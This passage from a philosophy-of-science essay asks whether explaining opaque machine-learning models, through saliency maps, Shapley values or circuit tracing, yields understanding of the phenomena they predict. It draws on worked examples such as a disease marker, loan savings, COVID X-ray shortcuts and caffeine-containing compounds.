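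The marker case partly supports them. Researchers can't investigate the connection between the marker and the disease until they know that the network uses the marker. Sullivan accepts some of this, since she relies on saliency maps to catch networks like the one that recognized snow instead of wolves. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she goes further and argues that a greater risk of harm from accepting a mistaken result (inductive risk) demands more transparency.

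However, researchers can find out what a network has learned without knowing how it works inside. Boge and Mosig give an example from particle physics, in which researchers trained a network to separate signals from background noise. Its performance hardly improved when they added quantities calculated from physical laws to the training data, but removing the information about those quantities from the data ruined it. The network had evidently learned the quantities on its own, but the physicists still didn't know where or how it stored them.

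Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the missing evidence. According to Jensen, networks discover informational connections that have good empirical support, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind them, a problem Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. That seems a better name for the problem with the marker, because the evidence that the marker goes with the disease is about as strong as it could be. Sullivan could answer that a link has to connect what the model relies on with the actual causes, and that there is no such link here. If that is what she means, she and Jensen disagree in this case mainly about what to call the problem.

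### Why a perfect model and a perfect explanation are not enough

One might hope that the problem will disappear as networks become more accurate and explanations more faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it won't. They represent the usual procedure as a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon, treated as a function from inputs to outcomes. The trained model h approximates f, and the explanation g approximates h. In the disease example, f maps people's DNA to their health, h is the network that uses the marker, and g is the statement that h uses the marker.

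Researchers check the two links separately. To check h, they compare its predictions with what happens to people. If the predictions are accurate, researchers have a reason to believe h's next prediction about who is ill. To check g, they compare it with what the model computes. If g matches well, they can describe what the model relies on. Neither check uses information about how the disease comes about, which is what researchers want to know, because they compare h only with outcomes and g only with the model.

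Sometimes further testing reveals the problem anyway. Oh and Jin describe how Alex DeGrave and colleagues investigated networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The images of infected and healthy people came from different sources, and the letters helped to tell the sources apart. At new hospitals, where the letters no longer helped, the networks lost about half their performance.

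More testing wouldn't distinguish the marker network from the gene network if the gene and the marker still went together in the new data. Even with another million records, the two networks would make the same prediction about everyone and get the same test results. One patient with the gene but not the marker would reveal the difference, but researchers would have to create such a patient or know where to look for one. Either way, they would need some idea about the disease that they didn't get from the network. The example Oh and Jin give is how patients lie or stand for an X-ray, which may go with the diagnosis in every hospital that anyone can test.

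Finally, Oh and Jin argue that a model may agree with the phenomenon for every input and use no misleading feature, yet still work quite differently from the phenomenon. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* likewise holds that networks can be useful to science without resembling their targets.

Suppose, in the loan example, that a borrower's savings after a year always equal the model's score. Borrowers keep whatever income is left after the debt, and lenders then charge them 2 for each unit of debt above 2. Both the original network and the rewritten one, which gives each borrower the same score as the original, predict these savings perfectly. But only the original has a neuron for the excess debt that lenders charge for. The rewritten network has a neuron for how far a debt falls short of 2, which lenders don't charge for.

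Suppose a researcher correctly traces the original network's circuit and concludes that lenders charge for excess debt. She is right, but only by luck, because if she had trained the rewritten network instead, she would have had equally good predictions and an equally faithful explanation but drawn a false conclusion about the lenders.

This last case is weaker than the marker case. If the networks are also right about what happens when someone changes a borrower's debt, both correctly predict the effect of paying off one unit. On Woodward's theory, that is already part of an explanation of the savings, whichever network the researcher has. A new mechanist would still want to know about the lenders' charges. But the researcher can't assume the predictions hold for such changes unless somebody has run an experiment on borrowers, changing their debts and recording what happened. Oh and Jin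 are right that the network and its explanation don't supply this evidence.

They also consider researchers who build causal assumptions into a model, for example by allowing it to use only features known to affect the disease. A faithful explanation of such a model may well describe the disease correctly. But the researchers supplied that part of the structure themselves, so they didn't discover it by explaining the model. The model can still work differently from the disease at finer levels of detail than they specified.

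So the chain can't support how-actually claims by itself. Oh and Jin think it can contribute how-possibly claims, but only with outside help. A network's use of the marker isn't enough to make it a serious candidate for the cause. Researchers also need a reason to think that such a stretch of DNA could affect the body, or a way to test whether it does.

### What people explain models for

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge separates the proximate aim of XAI from its ultimate aims, a distinction he takes from the biologist Ernst Mayr. The proximate cause of a warbler leaving on a particular day is that the weather turns cold, while the ultimate causes include the lack of food in winter. The proximate aim of XAI is always to explain some aspect of a model to somebody, but the ultimate aim depends on where people use the model.

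In medicine, the ultimate aim of explaining a model may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment. Boge mentions a conference that asked its audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot whose workings nobody knew but whose risk was 2%. All but one chose the human. When a company's hiring software rejects a Black woman because of her race, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible. Boge argues that in science the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon.

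An explanation can therefore show how a model makes its predictions and still fail at what people wanted it for. Knowing that the network relies on the marker lets the researchers understand exactly how it makes its predictions, and might help a hospital decide whether to use the network for diagnosis, but it doesn't help the researchers understand the disease.

Boge describes several ways to use a network to understand the phenomenon it predicts. Scientists may find out how the network approaches a problem and adopt that approach. They may find out which variables it uses and build an explanatory model that makes the same predictions. Or they may study the network's predictions without explaining the network, though Boge agrees with Räz and Beisbart that this gives them a weaker understanding. AlphaFold2, for example, learned from about 170,000 known structures to predict the shapes of proteins.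 Biologists now know the shapes of many more proteins, but the predictions don't explain why proteins fold into those shapes.

### Testing explanations on the world

Boge and Mosig want scientists to treat an XAI output as a source of hypotheses about the world and then test these hypotheses with new evidence. A good test is one where rival explanations make opposite predictions. To make this precise, they use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E, given what scientists already know:

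power = [P(H if E) − P(H if not E)] / [P(H if E) + P(H if not E)]

P(H if E) is the probability of H once scientists have observed E. The explanatory power is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

Let H be the hypothesis that the gene causes the disease. Its rival is that the marker does, and the researchers initially give each a probability of ½. Each hypothesis has a power of 0 to explain another record of a patient with both the gene and the marker, because both predict it equally well, and the probabilities stay at ½ however many such records are added. Now suppose the researchers breed mice that carry the gene but not the marker, and each mouse has a 99% chance of falling ill if the gene is the cause and a 1% chance if the marker is. If one mouse falls ill, the probability of H rises to 0.99, and if it stays healthy,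 the probability drops to 0.01. The power of H to explain an illness is therefore (0.99 − 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.01) = 0.98, and the rival's power is −0.98.

Boge and Mosig's best example comes from a 2021 study in which Christian Feldmann and colleagues trained models to recognize drug-like compounds that act on two targets in the body instead of one. They used Shapley values to find the parts of the molecules that mattered most to the predictions. In some cases these parts together formed caffeine. The models also misclassified nearly all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which is further evidence that they were using it.

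The researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study of other caffeine-derived molecules that also acted on two targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that the connection with caffeine is not an artefact of the method or the sample. That seems right, but the connection is only modest evidence that caffeine causes the effect. Something else that these molecules share could be responsible, as the gene was in the case of the marker. The single-target compounds also show that caffeine isn't always enough. Boge and Mosig suggest further tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether the molecule still acts on both targets.

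They are stricter about two studies of cancer. In one, researchers stained tissue samples to check whether a network that detected tumours based its detections on the tumours themselves. It did, but this only confirmed an explanation of the network. In the other, a network relied on features that scientists had already linked to a type of tumour, so it provided no new explanation to test.

### What the gap means for Khalifa's thesis

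None of this refutes Khalifa's view that to understand why people have a disease, one has to know an explanation of why they have it. The researcher who knows only that the network uses the marker has an explanation of the network's prediction, so Khalifa would expect her to understand the prediction but not the disease. The example refutes only the assumption that one explanation will serve for both.

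His thesis doesn't require her to understand the network first, either. A colleague who discovers the gene by breeding mice can understand the disease without ever having heard of the network. Explaining the network may be the quickest way to find a hypothesis worth testing, but that would make the explanation useful for discovery, not necessary for understanding the disease.

Schelling's model offers a how-possibly explanation of segregation. People who know the model appear to understand something about segregation, even if they don't know the correct explanation for any real city. A reductionist can reply that they understand why segregation could arise from preferences alone, and that they know a correct explanation of that. Sullivan, citing joint work with Khalifa, agrees that this doesn't yet explain why real places are segregated.

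Khalifa's two versions of the thesis have different implications for the lucky researcher with the original savings network. In 2012 he required knowledge, and a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge, so she doesn't understand why borrowers' savings shrink. On his 2017 scale, believing a correct explanation is enough for minimal understanding. She therefore understands slightly why the savings shrink, while a colleague who was just as careful but happened to train the rewritten network doesn't understand it at all. To understand it better, she has to compare rival explanations, as Boge and Mosig also recommend, using evidence about borrowers and lenders such as loan contracts.
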